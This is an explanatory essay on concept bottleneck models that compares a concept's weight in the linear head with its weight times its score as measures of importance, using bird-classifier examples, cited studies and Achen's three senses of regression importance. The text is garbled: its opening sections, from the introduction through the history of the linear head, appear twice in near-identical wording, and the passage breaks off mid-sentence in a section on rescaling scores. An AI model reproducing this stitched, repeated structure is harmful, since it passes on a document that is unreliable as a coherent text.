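# Weight magnitude and weight times activation as measures of concept importance in concept bottleneck models

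## How a concept bottleneck model turns concept scores into a prediction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named concepts, then predicts its class from those scores alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "red plumage" and "webbed feet", and the class might be the species. In most CBMs, the second stage multiplies each concept score by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. People hope to use this sum to explain why the model chose "cardinal", for example. But they could measure a concept's importance by its weight or by its weight times its score, and these two measures often rank the concepts differently.

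Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but the idea was older. By their account, researchers had built face recognition and animal identification systems of this kind around 2009, and neural networks that predict a class directly from pixels later became more accurate. Koh and colleagues found that a modern network with a layer of concepts in the middle could be nearly as accurate as one without it. Their best CBM misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, against 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. On knee x-rays, the best CBMs graded arthritis with slightly lower error than the ordinary network.

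### From the input to concept scores

Koh and colleagues write the model as $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ maps the input $x$ to one number per concept, and $f$ maps those numbers to the prediction. The concept layer is a bottleneck because $f$ receives no other information about the input. Their bird model used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, to classify birds into 200 species. Their x-ray model used 10 clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

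The first stage is usually a large neural network, and it is no easier to understand than any other. For the birds, Koh and colleagues took a pretrained image network and trained it further until each unit in the concept layer matched one annotated attribute. A CBM therefore makes it easier to understand how the concept scores lead to a prediction, but not how the pixels led to a high score for "red plumage".

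This stage outputs a concept score, which many papers call the concept's activation. What the score measures varies between CBMs. Koh and colleagues mostly connected their bird classifier to concept logits, which are raw numbers of any size that the sigmoid function would convert into probabilities between 0 and 1. When they connected it to the probabilities instead, species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, although correcting the concepts by hand then worked better. *Clarity* (2026), a paper on sparse CBMs, uses scores between 0 and 1. Other CBMs use the similarity between an image and a phrase, as measured by a network trained on captioned pictures. A score of 0.3 therefore means a 57% chance that the concept is present if the score is a logit, and a 30% chance if it is a probability. If it is a similarity, it means little without the scores of other images for comparison. A score can also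 carry information about the class that the concept's name does not express. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) investigates this problem, known as information leakage, on the same bird dataset.

### From concept scores to a class score

The second stage, in the usual design, is a linear head. Call the concept scores $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Each class $r$ has its own weight $w_{r,k}$ for every concept $k$ and its own bias term $b_r$, and the class score is

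$$s_r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{r,k}\, c_k + b_r .$$

The class score is also called the class logit. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) write the scores for all classes at once as $W_F\, g(z) + b_F$, where $z$ is the image network's internal description of the input, $g(z)$ is the list of concept scores, $W_F$ is the table of weights and $b_F$ is the list of bias terms. For the 112 concepts and 200 species of the original bird model, the table has 22,400 weights.

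The weight $w_{r,k}$ is the same for every input once training is done, while the score $c_k$ changes from one image to the next. If a score of 0 counts as no evidence, their product is the contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ on a given image. The bias term belongs to no concept and shifts the class score by the same amount for every image.

A class score is not yet a probability. To get one, the model applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each class score and divides by the total over all classes:

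$$p_r = \frac{e^{s_r}}{\sum_{q} e^{s_q}} .$$

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score gets the highest probability. The probability of one class therefore depends on the scores of all the others. The contributions and the bias term add up exactly to the class score, but not to the probability. A concept that raises the score of "cardinal" by 2 does not change its probability if it also raises every other class's score by 2.

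Training picks the weights and bias terms that make the correct classes probable on the training images. Left alone, it would give nearly every concept some weight for nearly every class, and a list of 4,000 small weights is not much of an explanation. Many CBMs therefore add a sparsity penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. The common choice is the elastic net,

$$\lambda \left[ \alpha \sum_{r,k} |w_{r,k}| + (1-\alpha)\, \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{r,k} w_{r,k}^2 \right],$$

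where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values does most of the work. It charges the same price for every unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a weight survives only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. The rest go to exactly zero. (The squared part charges less and less as a weight shrinks, so by itself it makes weights small but rarely zero.) A head trained this way is a sparse head. A zero in it is easy to read: that concept plays no part in that class's score on any image. The weights that survive are harder to read, since the penalty has shrunk them too.

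### How the linear head became the usual choice

In 2020, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the head for the birds and a small three-layer network for the x-rays. They based their case for interpretability on intervention, which means changing a concept score by hand and watching the prediction, rather than on reading weights. A radiologist could lower the score for joint space narrowing, for example, and find that the model no longer predicted severe arthritis. On the x-rays, replacing two of the model's concept scores with the true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-grade scale. When Koh and colleagues swapped the three-layer network for a linear layer, such corrections helped less, even though the model's accuracy beforehand was about the same. They could not explain the difference. The original paper therefore contains some evidence against linear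 heads, at least for users who want to correct the model as well as read it.

The argument from weights became prominent two years later. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) turned networks that others had already trained into CBMs. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal space, measured how far an input lay along that direction, and trained a simple predictor on the results. They wanted the predictor to be simple so that a person could see which concepts the model relies on, and an expert who spotted something odd could edit the model directly. They chose a sparse linear model followed by a softmax, though a decision tree would also have been simple enough, and presented the linear model's largest weights for each class as the explanation of that class.

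How much accuracy a CBM loses depends mostly on its concepts. With eight concepts, a CBM nearly matched the original network at telling malignant from benign skin lesions, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with 170 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the concept list was too poor for such fine distinctions, and a richer list, with concepts described in words, raised accuracy to 60%.

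Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, then applied the method to ImageNet, a standard dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They had the language model GPT-3 propose the concepts, so nobody had to annotate images by hand. The resulting model has 4,505 concepts and about 4.5 million weights in its head. A sparsity penalty with $\alpha = 0.99$ left 34,550 of those weights nonzero, or about 35 per class. The model classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network. They also put a sparse head on the original network, without any concepts, and it classified 74.4% correctly. If that comparison is fair, sparsity accounts for less than half of the drop in accuracy.

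A sparse linear head was also attractive for a practical reason. Once the first stage is fixed, fitting the head is a well-understood statistical problem that fast software can solve. Srivastava and colleagues use the same solver and the same kind of penalty. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) follow the earlier papers in using both in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, although their first stage is quite different. They extract the concepts from a trained network's internal features and have a language model name them.

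A linear predictor is now the convention. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of the field, calls linear layers "by far the most popular" predictor, and its table lists them for 71 of 108 publications. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) likewise finds a simple linear model in most interpretable designs and discusses a handful of exceptions. In one, the neural additive model, each concept score passes through its own small network before the results are summed. In another, the system blends the separate predictions of several linear models. These exceptions exist because a plain sum restricts how a model can combine evidence. A one-point rise in the score for "webbed feet" changes the class score by the same amount whatever else is in the picture, so a linear head cannot express that a concept matters only when another is present.

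The convention has even reached language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, around a concept layer that draws on a library of over 33,000 concepts. Here the "classes" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can produce. Each concept $i$ has a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$, and each token $y$ has a vector $W_y$. Because the last layer is linear, the named concepts' share of the score for token $y$ is

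$$\sum_i k_i \,\bigl(K_i^{\top} W_y\bigr),$$

so the number $K_i^{\top} W_y$ plays the part of the weight, and $k_i$ that of the concept score. The full score also includes a similar sum over learned features that have no names, and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown involves no approximation.

People who call a linear head interpretable mostly mean that exactness. *Concept frustration* (2026) likewise describes CBMs as directly interpretable because their predictions are linear functions of concepts with human labels. Oikarinen and colleagues contrast CBMs with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain an opaque model after training by approximating it around one input, which can be inaccurate. I think the contrast is fair, because a CBM with a linear head needs no such approximation. The terms of the sum are the actual computation.

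## How a concept bottleneck model turns concept scores into a prediction

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "red plumage" or "webbed feet" for a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the class, such as the species, from those scores alone. In most CBMs the second stage is a weighted sum: the model multiplies each concept score by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. This sum is meant to show why the model chose a class such as "cardinal". A concept's importance can be measured by its weight or by its weight times its score, and the two measures often rank the concepts differently.

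Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. By their account, researchers had built face recognition and animal identification systems of this kind around 2009, but neural networks that go straight from pixels to a class then overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues found that a modern network with a layer of concepts in the middle could nearly match the accuracy of one without. On bird photographs, their best CBM misidentified the species in 19.9% of cases, against 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. When grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the best CBMs had a slightly lower error than the ordinary network.

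### From the input to concept scores

Koh and colleagues write the model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the input $x$ to one number per concept and $f$ maps those numbers to a prediction. The concept layer is a bottleneck because $f$ receives no other information about the input. Their bird model used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, for 200 species. Their x-ray model used 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

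The first stage is usually a large neural network, and it is as hard to understand as any other. For the birds, it was a pretrained image network, trained further so that each unit in the concept layer would match one annotated attribute. A CBM can explain how the concept scores lead to a prediction, but not how the pixels led to a high score for "red plumage".

The concept score that this stage produces, which many papers call the concept's activation, is a different kind of quantity in different CBMs. Koh and colleagues mostly connected their bird classifier to concept logits, which are numbers of any size that the sigmoid function would convert into probabilities between 0 and 1. When they connected it to the probabilities instead, species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, although correcting the concepts by hand then worked better. *Clarity* (2026), a paper on sparse CBMs, uses scores between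 0 and 1. Other CBMs use the similarity between an image and a phrase, computed by a network trained on captioned pictures. A score of 0.3 therefore means a 57% chance that the concept is present if it is a logit, and a 30% chance if it is a probability. If it is a similarity, it means little without the scores of other images for comparison. A score can also carry information about the class that the concept's name does not express. This problem is known as information leakage, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) investigates it on the same bird dataset.

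### From concept scores to a class score

The second stage, in the usual design, is a linear head. Call the concept scores $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Each class $r$ has its own weight $w_{r,k}$ for every concept $k$ and its own bias term $b_r$, and the class score is

$$s_r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{r,k}\, c_k + b_r .$$

The class score is also called the class logit. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) write all the class scores together as $W_F\, g(z) + b_F$, where $z$ is the image network's internal description of the input, $g(z)$ is the list of concept scores, $W_F$ is the table of weights and $b_F$ is the list of bias terms. For the original bird model, which has 112 concepts and 200 species, the table has 22,400 weights.

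Training fixes the weight $w_{r,k}$, which is then the same for every input, while the score $c_k$ changes from one image to the next. Their product is the contribution of concept $k$ to class $r$ on this input, if a score of 0 counts as no evidence. The bias term, which belongs to no concept, raises or lowers the class score by the same amount for every image.

A class score is not yet a probability. To get one, the model applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each class score and divides by the total over all classes:

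$$p_r = \frac{e^{s_r}}{\sum_{q} e^{s_q}} .$$

The results are positive and add up to 1, and the class with the highest score gets the highest probability. The probability of one class therefore depends on the scores of all the others. For example, a concept that raises the score of "cardinal" by 2 does not change its probability if it also raises every other class's score by 2. The contributions and the bias term add up exactly to the class score, but not to the probability.

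Training looks for weights and bias terms that make the correct classes probable on the training images. Without any further constraint, nearly every concept ends up with some weight for nearly every class, and a list of 4,000 small weights is not much of an explanation. Many CBMs therefore add a sparsity penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. The common choice is the elastic net,

$$\lambda \left[ \alpha \sum_{r,k} |w_{r,k}| + (1-\alpha)\, \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{r,k} w_{r,k}^2 \right],$$

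where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha$ the balance between its two parts. The part with absolute values is the one that produces zeros. Its cost per unit of weight stays the same however small the weight already is, so a weight remains only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. The rest go to exactly zero. (The squared part costs less and less as a weight shrinks, so by itself it makes weights small but rarely zero.) A head trained this way is a sparse head. A zero in it is easy to read: that concept plays no part in that class's score on any image. The remaining weights are harder to read, since the penalty has shrunk them too.

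### How the linear head became the usual choice

In 2020, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the head for the birds but a small three-layer network for the x-rays. They based their case for interpretability on intervention, which means changing a concept score by hand and watching the prediction, rather than on reading weights. For instance, a radiologist could check whether the model would still have predicted severe arthritis if the score for joint space narrowing had been lower. On the x-rays, replacing two of the model's concept scores with the true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-grade scale. When the researchers replaced the three-layer network with a linear layer, such corrections helped less, even though the model's accuracy beforehand was about the same, and they could not explain why. The original paper therefore contains some evidence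 against linear heads, at least for users who want to correct the model as well as interpret it.

The argument that weights explain a CBM's predictions became prominent two years later, with *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022). Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou turned networks that were already trained into CBMs. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal space, measured how far an input lies along that direction, and trained a simple predictor on the results. They wanted the predictor to be simple so that a person could see which concepts the model relies on, and an expert who spotted something odd could edit the model directly. A decision tree would also have been simple in this sense, but they chose a sparse linear model followed by a softmax, and presented its weights as the explanation.

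How much this lowers accuracy depends a good deal on the concepts. With eight concepts for telling malignant from benign skin lesions, the CBM nearly matched the original network, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with 170 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the concept list was too poor for such fine distinctions, and a longer list, with concepts described in words, raised accuracy to 60%.

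In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) then applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and nobody had to annotate images with them by hand. The resulting model has 4,505 concepts and about 4.5 million weights in its head. A sparsity penalty with $\alpha = 0.99$ left 34,550 of those weights nonzero, or about 35 per class. The model classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network. With a sparse head and no concepts, the original network got 74.4%. If that comparison is fair, sparsity accounts for less than half of the drop in accuracy.

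A sparse linear head was also practical, because once the first stage is fixed, fitting the head is a well-understood statistical problem with fast software to solve it. Srivastava and colleagues use the same solver and the same kind of penalty. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) do the same, following the earlier papers, although their first stage is quite different. They extract the concepts from a trained network's own internal features and have a language model name them.

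Using a linear layer for this step is now a convention. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls linear layers "by far the most popular" predictor and lists one for 71 of the 108 publications in its table. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) likewise finds a simple linear model in most interpretability work and discusses a few exceptions. One is the neural additive model, which passes each concept score through its own small network before summing the results. Another blends the separate predictions of several linear models. Such alternatives can be useful because a plain sum limits how evidence can be combined. A given rise in the score for "webbed feet" changes the class score by the same amount whatever the other concept scores are, so a linear head can't represent a concept that matters only when another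 is present.

The convention has even reached language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, around a concept layer, and assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts to train it. Here the "classes" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can produce. Each concept $i$ has a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$, and each token $y$ has a vector $W_y$. Because the last layer is linear, the named concepts' share of the score for token $y$ is

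$$\sum_i k_i \,\bigl(K_i^{\top} W_y\bigr),$$

so the number $K_i^{\top} W_y$ plays the part of the weight. The full score also includes a similar sum over learned features that have no names, and a remainder. Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown involves no approximation.

People call a linear head interpretable mainly because of that exactness. *Concept frustration* (2026) likewise attributes the direct interpretability of CBMs to their predictions being linear functions of concepts with human labels. Oikarinen and colleagues contrast this with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain an opaque model after training by approximating it around one input, and that are not always accurate. Explaining a linear head requires no approximation because the terms of the sum are the actual computation.

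### Weight or weight times score

Even when we know every term of the sum, which concept mattered most can depend on whether we measure importance by the size of a concept's weight or by the size of its weight times its score on this input.

Recent papers support both measures, often in passing. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) states that a concept's importance in a CBM depends on the magnitude of the classifier's coefficients, which are its weights. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), which predicts pain levels from the faces of sheep, treats the table of weights as a global explanation, meaning one that covers the model's behavior over all inputs. De Santis and colleagues argue that a concept's contribution must include both the weight and the concept score, and they use the product for local explanations, which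 explain the prediction on one input. They also draw diagrams of the weights. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the papers are quite possibly answering different questions.

To illustrate the choice, suppose a CBM for birds has only three concepts, and its class "cardinal" has a bias term of −13. The table gives the weights for that class, the concept scores for one photograph, and the mean and standard deviation of each concept's score over the training images.

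| Concept | Weight for "cardinal" | Training mean | Standard deviation | Score on this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Has a beak | 40 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Webbed feet | −20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The class score for "cardinal" is

$$25 \times 0.28 + 40 \times 0.31 + (-20) \times 0.10 - 13 = 7.0 + 12.4 - 2.0 - 13 = 4.4 .$$

The concept scores are meant to measure similarity between the image and each phrase, so 0.31 for "has a beak" does not mean a 31% chance of a beak. The sum does not use the means or standard deviations. Whether the model predicts "cardinal" with a score of 4.4 depends on the scores of the other classes. With only one other class, softmax gives "cardinal" a probability of 88% if that class scores 2.4 and 12% if it scores 6.4.

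## What a weight measures and what a contribution measures

A weight measures how much the class score changes for each one-unit rise in a concept score, with every other concept score held fixed ($\partial s_r / \partial c_k = w_{r,k}$). A contribution, the weight times the concept score, measures how much of one input's class score comes from that concept. In the cardinal example, the weight of 25 for "red plumage" means that a red-plumage score 0.01 higher would raise the class score by 0.25. The contribution of 7.0 is the amount that red plumage added to this photograph's class score.

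The difference is clearest when a concept score can only be 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Suppose a model gives "crest" a weight of 5 for "cardinal" and "thick bill" a weight of 2. In one photograph the bird's crest lies flat, so the model scores "crest" 0 and "thick bill" 1. The crest contributes $5 \times 0 = 0$ and the bill contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$. An explanation that ranked concepts by weight would put the crest first, although it added nothing to the "cardinal" score in this photograph. It would have added 5 points if it had been visible.

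### Why neither list can replace the other

The weights for "cardinal" are the same for every picture, so they can't by themselves explain why the model called one picture a cardinal and not another. In a CBM, only the concept scores differ between pictures, so the explanation has to include them.

One picture's contributions are an equally poor guide to the model. In the photograph with the flat crest, "crest" contributes 0, as does any concept with a weight of zero, so someone who saw only the contributions couldn't tell "crest", the most heavily weighted concept, from one the model doesn't use. When a concept's score isn't zero, a user who knows the score can divide the contribution by it to recover the weight, but most bar charts of contributions leave out most of the concepts.

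Debot and Marra, in *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, call global interpretability a stronger criterion than local interpretability. They give logistic regression as one example of a globally interpretable model, because people can inspect its weights. This ranking seems right for a linear head, since a user who knows the weights can calculate the contributions for any input from its concept scores, though not from the weights alone.

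A real prediction shows how far the two rankings can diverge. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, built a CBM that extracts its concepts from a trained network's internal activity, and labelled some of them by hand afterwards. The model mistook a photograph of an electric ray for a stingray. These are the five largest contributions to its "stingray" score:

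| Concept | Weight for "stingray" | Concept score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue/green dots | 0.30 | 5.87 | 1.77 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 0.68 | 2.45 | 1.67 |
| Dotted ray skin | −0.72 | 1.30 | −0.93 |
| Green | −0.21 | 1.75 | −0.36 |
| (no label) | −0.17 | 1.19 | −0.20 |

(The products are slightly off because the weights are rounded.) Ranking the top three concepts by weight reverses their order. "Blue/green dots" has less than half the weight of either skin concept, but it contributes the most because its score is high. The five contributions add up to 1.94, and the full class score was 1.97, so these five concepts account for nearly all of it. Someone trying to find out what went wrong with this photograph should start with the dots, but would start with the skin concepts if they looked only at the weights.

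### Flow diagrams and bar charts

Oikarinen and colleagues' paper on label-free CBMs has a separate display for each quantity. They show weights in a flow diagram (a Sankey diagram), where lines run from concepts to two similar classes and a wider line means a larger weight. In their ImageNet model, "citrus fruit" has strong links to both "orange" and "lemon". Orange colours are linked to "orange", while yellow colours and limes are linked to "lemon". In a model that recognizes places, "a high elevation" is linked to both "mountain" and "mountain snowy", but "lava" and "crater" are linked only to "mountain". They present these diagrams as a way to understand the model globally, and the diagrams work well for this because a reader can quickly see what the model uses to tell two classes apart and whether it makes sense.

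The paper explains a single image using a bar chart of the contributions with the largest absolute values. Each contribution is a concept's standardized score multiplied by its weight. A standardized score of 0 means average, and a negative score means below average. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the longest bar is for "a red head". The lack of "a rosy breast" also makes the model more confident.

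The flow diagrams omit weights smaller than 0.05 in absolute value, while the largest are usually between 0.5 and 1. That's reasonable for an overview, but a concept with a weight of 0.04 and a standardized score of 5 contributes 0.20, as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.4. The first concept could appear in a bar chart but never in a flow diagram. Both displays put "NOT" in front of some concepts, but it marks a negative weight in the flow diagram and a negative score in the bar chart.

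Contributions can also be shown as percentages. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) calculated these with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. With a single linear layer, each concept's share is proportional to its weight times its score. For one photograph of a Baltimore oriole, 38 of the 112 concepts had a share, led by white upperparts (6.04%), yellow as the primary colour (5.83%) and a multi-coloured tail (5.39%). Furby and colleagues propose this share as a measure of a concept's importance, partly so that users know which concepts to check and correct. Percentages are easy to read when all the contributions are positive, but awkward when some are negative. In the cardinal example, the beak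 would get 71%, red plumage 40% and webbed feet −11%.

### Ranking by weight when every score is 0 or 1

Some recent work ranks concepts by weight alone. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept's importance for a class as the absolute value of its weight. The paper's CBM learns its own concepts, each with a score of exactly 0 or 1. A language model then names each concept by comparing the classes that switch it on with those that don't.

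Weight magnitude is easier to defend as a measure of importance when every concept score is 0 or 1 than it is in most CBMs. A one-unit rise is then a change that can actually occur, from absent to present, and it means the same for every concept. The absolute weight is both the amount the class score changes when the concept switches and the size of the concept's contribution whenever it is present. In the cardinal model, by contrast, a one-unit rise in the score for "has a beak" would be 100 standard deviations, a change too large for any photograph to produce.

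Weight magnitude still doesn't explain individual predictions. For Bewick's wren, a songbird, the five top-ranked concepts have absolute weights between 0.084 and 0.107. In correctly classified photographs, two of the five have a score of 0 and so contribute nothing. One of these is habitat, which is scored 1 for open grassland and 0 for dense shrubland, where the wren lives.

Park and colleagues also examine a photograph of a Bewick's wren that the model misclassified, this time comparing scores rather than weights. Four of the top five concepts had the opposite of their usual value. Given the weights, these four changes could have lowered the "Bewick's wren" score by at most 0.36. Whether they lowered it at all depends on the signs of the weights, which the importance measure discards.

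### Sensitivity and contribution

Researchers who study explanations of neural networks in general make the same distinction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 .$$

The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better invested in $x_2$. But where an investor's money came from also depends on how much they put into each. Someone who put \$10,000 into $x_1$ and \$500 into $x_2$ would end up with \$15,500, of which \$10,500 came from $x_1$.

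Ancona and colleagues use "local" and "global" in a way that can confuse readers of the CBM literature. They call the slope a local attribution, because it describes tiny changes around one input, and a feature's whole effect relative to a baseline a global attribution. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the words the same way and notes that other work doesn't. These terms make sense in a deep network, where the slope changes from input to input. In a linear head the slope is the same for every input, so CBM papers call the weights the global explanation and the contributions the local one.

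*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) concludes that methods based on plain slopes measure sensitivity and are unsuitable for finding a feature's effect on one prediction. In a regression example where three features have linear effects, two of these methods gave each of those features a relevance of about 1 on every input, whatever the feature's value.

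For a linear model, weight times score is arguably the only reasonable way to divide up a class score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers methods that meet three conditions. Roughly, the attributions must add up to the output, a feature that the model doesn't use must get nothing, and if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions must be the sums of theirs. A linear head can be treated as a sum of $K$ tiny models, each of which outputs $w_{r,k}\,c_k$ and uses only concept $k$. Under these conditions, each concept gets all of its own model's output and nothing from the other models, so its attribution equals its contribution. This argument assumes that a score of 0 counts as no evidence. It also covers only how to divide one class score, and a person might reasonably mean something else by "importance".

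### Achen's three senses of importance

Social scientists had this problem with linear regression long before CBMs existed. In *Interpreting and using regression*, the political scientist Christopher Achen (1982) distinguished three senses in which a variable can be important, which correspond to the coefficient, the coefficient times the variable's mean, and the standardized coefficient. A CBM user might want to know a concept's importance in any of these senses.

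The coefficient is the CBM's weight, and it is useful for working out how a score would change. For example, if a radiologist thinks the model has overrated the narrowing of a joint, she needs the weight and the size of her correction to calculate how far the class score would fall.

A concept's coefficient times its mean activation is known as level importance. It measures how much of the average class score comes from that concept, which a developer might want to know when a class scores high on nearly every image.

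The standardized coefficient measures a variable's importance for the dispersion (spread) of the outcome. It is the coefficient times the variable's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. That divisor is the same for every concept in a class, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This measure is useful for finding which concepts make the class score vary between images.

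For the cardinal model, the three measures are as follows, without that last division:

| Concept | Weight | Weight × mean | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plumage | 25 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Has a beak | 40 | 12.0 | 0.4 |
| Webbed feet | −20 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

"Has a beak" ranks first by weight and by level, and last by dispersion. All three rankings are correct. The model is very sensitive to the beak score, which contributes a large part of the typical "cardinal" score. But the beak score hardly varies, so it does little to separate one photograph from another.

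Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, considers only dispersion importance, not level importance. She notes that if the variables are uncorrelated, the variance the model explains is the sum of one term per variable, the square of its coefficient times its standard deviation. For the cardinal model that would be $1.00 + 0.16 + 1.00 = 2.16$, with the beak contributing about 7%. If the variables are correlated, as concept scores usually are, it is not obvious how to divide the total among them.

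I would guess that most people who ask which concept mattered mean something close to dispersion. A survey of economists in Sterck's *Beyond the Stars* (2016) provides some evidence for this. A large majority understood a variable's economic importance as its contribution to deviations in the level of the outcome, though Sterck considers standardized coefficients an imperfect measure of that.

### From single contributions to a global measure

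Contributions computed for many inputs can also describe the whole model. Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning presents a weight plot, which shows each weight as a dot and its confidence interval as a line, and an effect plot, which shows a box plot of weight times value over all the data for each feature. In *Visual Interpretation*, Molnar finds weights more meaningful after multiplying them by the feature values, since switching a person's height from metres to centimetres changes the weight but not the effect. In the cardinal model, the box for "has a beak" would be very narrow and sit around 12.0. The boxes for the other two concepts would be closer to zero and more than twice as wide.

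The same plot can explain a single prediction. In *Explain Individual Predictions*, Molnar marks the effects for one day as crosses on top of the boxes. His model predicts 1,571 bicycle rentals for that day, against an average of 4,504. The crosses show two reasons for the low prediction. The temperature effect was low because it was 2 degrees that day, and the upward trend in rentals had not added much by early 2011.

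Researchers often want one number per concept rather than a box plot, and the obvious choice is the average contribution over the dataset. Because the weight is constant, this average is just the weight times the mean score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{r,k}\,c_k^{(i)} = w_{r,k}\,\bar{c}_k ,$$

where $c_k^{(i)}$ is the score of concept $k$ on input $i$, $N$ is the number of inputs and $\bar{c}_k$ is the mean score. So the average contribution is Achen's level importance. Similarly, the standard deviation of the contributions is $|w_{r,k}|$ times the standard deviation of the scores, which is his dispersion importance before the division by the outcome's spread.

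The signed average can be seriously misleading when scores can be negative, because positive and negative contributions cancel. A concept that adds 6 points to half the images and subtracts 6 from the other half has an average contribution of 0, although it may determine every prediction. With standardized scores, like those in Oikarinen and colleagues' bar charts, every concept has an average contribution of 0 over the training data, whatever its weight, because its mean score is 0.

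Two common ways around this are to average the absolute values of the contributions and to use their standard deviation. Rousseeuw (2024) does the second in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*. He subtracts each variable's mean before multiplying by the coefficient, so the signed averages are all zero, and then orders the variables by the spread of the results. In a model of fuel consumption fitted to data on 297 cars, the car's weight ranks first, followed by acceleration, fuel type and which wheels are driven. Like Molnar, Rousseeuw also uses his plot for single cases. One loan applicant, a woman in her sixties who wanted a small, short loan to buy a television, had a predicted chance of success above 90%. Everything about her application except the high interest rate raised the prediction above average.

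The choice between these measures can change the ranking. In the earlier model with scores of 0 and 1, imagine that 10% of the training images show a crest and 50% show a thick bill. The crest, with its weight of 5, has an average absolute contribution of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For the bill, with its weight of 2, both values are 1.0. The bill ranks first by average and the crest ranks first by spread, because a rare concept can have a low average even if its effect is large when it appears.

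A concept's average contribution also depends on which images are included. If 90% of the photographs that the model classifies as cardinals show a crest and all of them show a thick bill, the crest's average contribution over those photographs is 4.5 and the bill's is 2.0. This is the better average for finding out what the model usually relies on when it predicts "cardinal". But the crest's contribution is still 0 for the photograph with the flat crest.

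## How the scale of concept scores changes the weights

A weight is the change in class score per unit of concept score, so its size depends on the unit. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives an example from a survey of men's earnings. In a model of the logarithm of earnings, the coefficient of height is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 if it is in millimetres and 1,549 if it is in miles. Height is equally important in all three cases. Concept scores also have units, but these are easy to overlook because they have no names.

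### The same predictions with any weights

Suppose someone multiplies every score of concept $k$ by a positive constant $a_k$, and divides that concept's weight for every class by the same constant:

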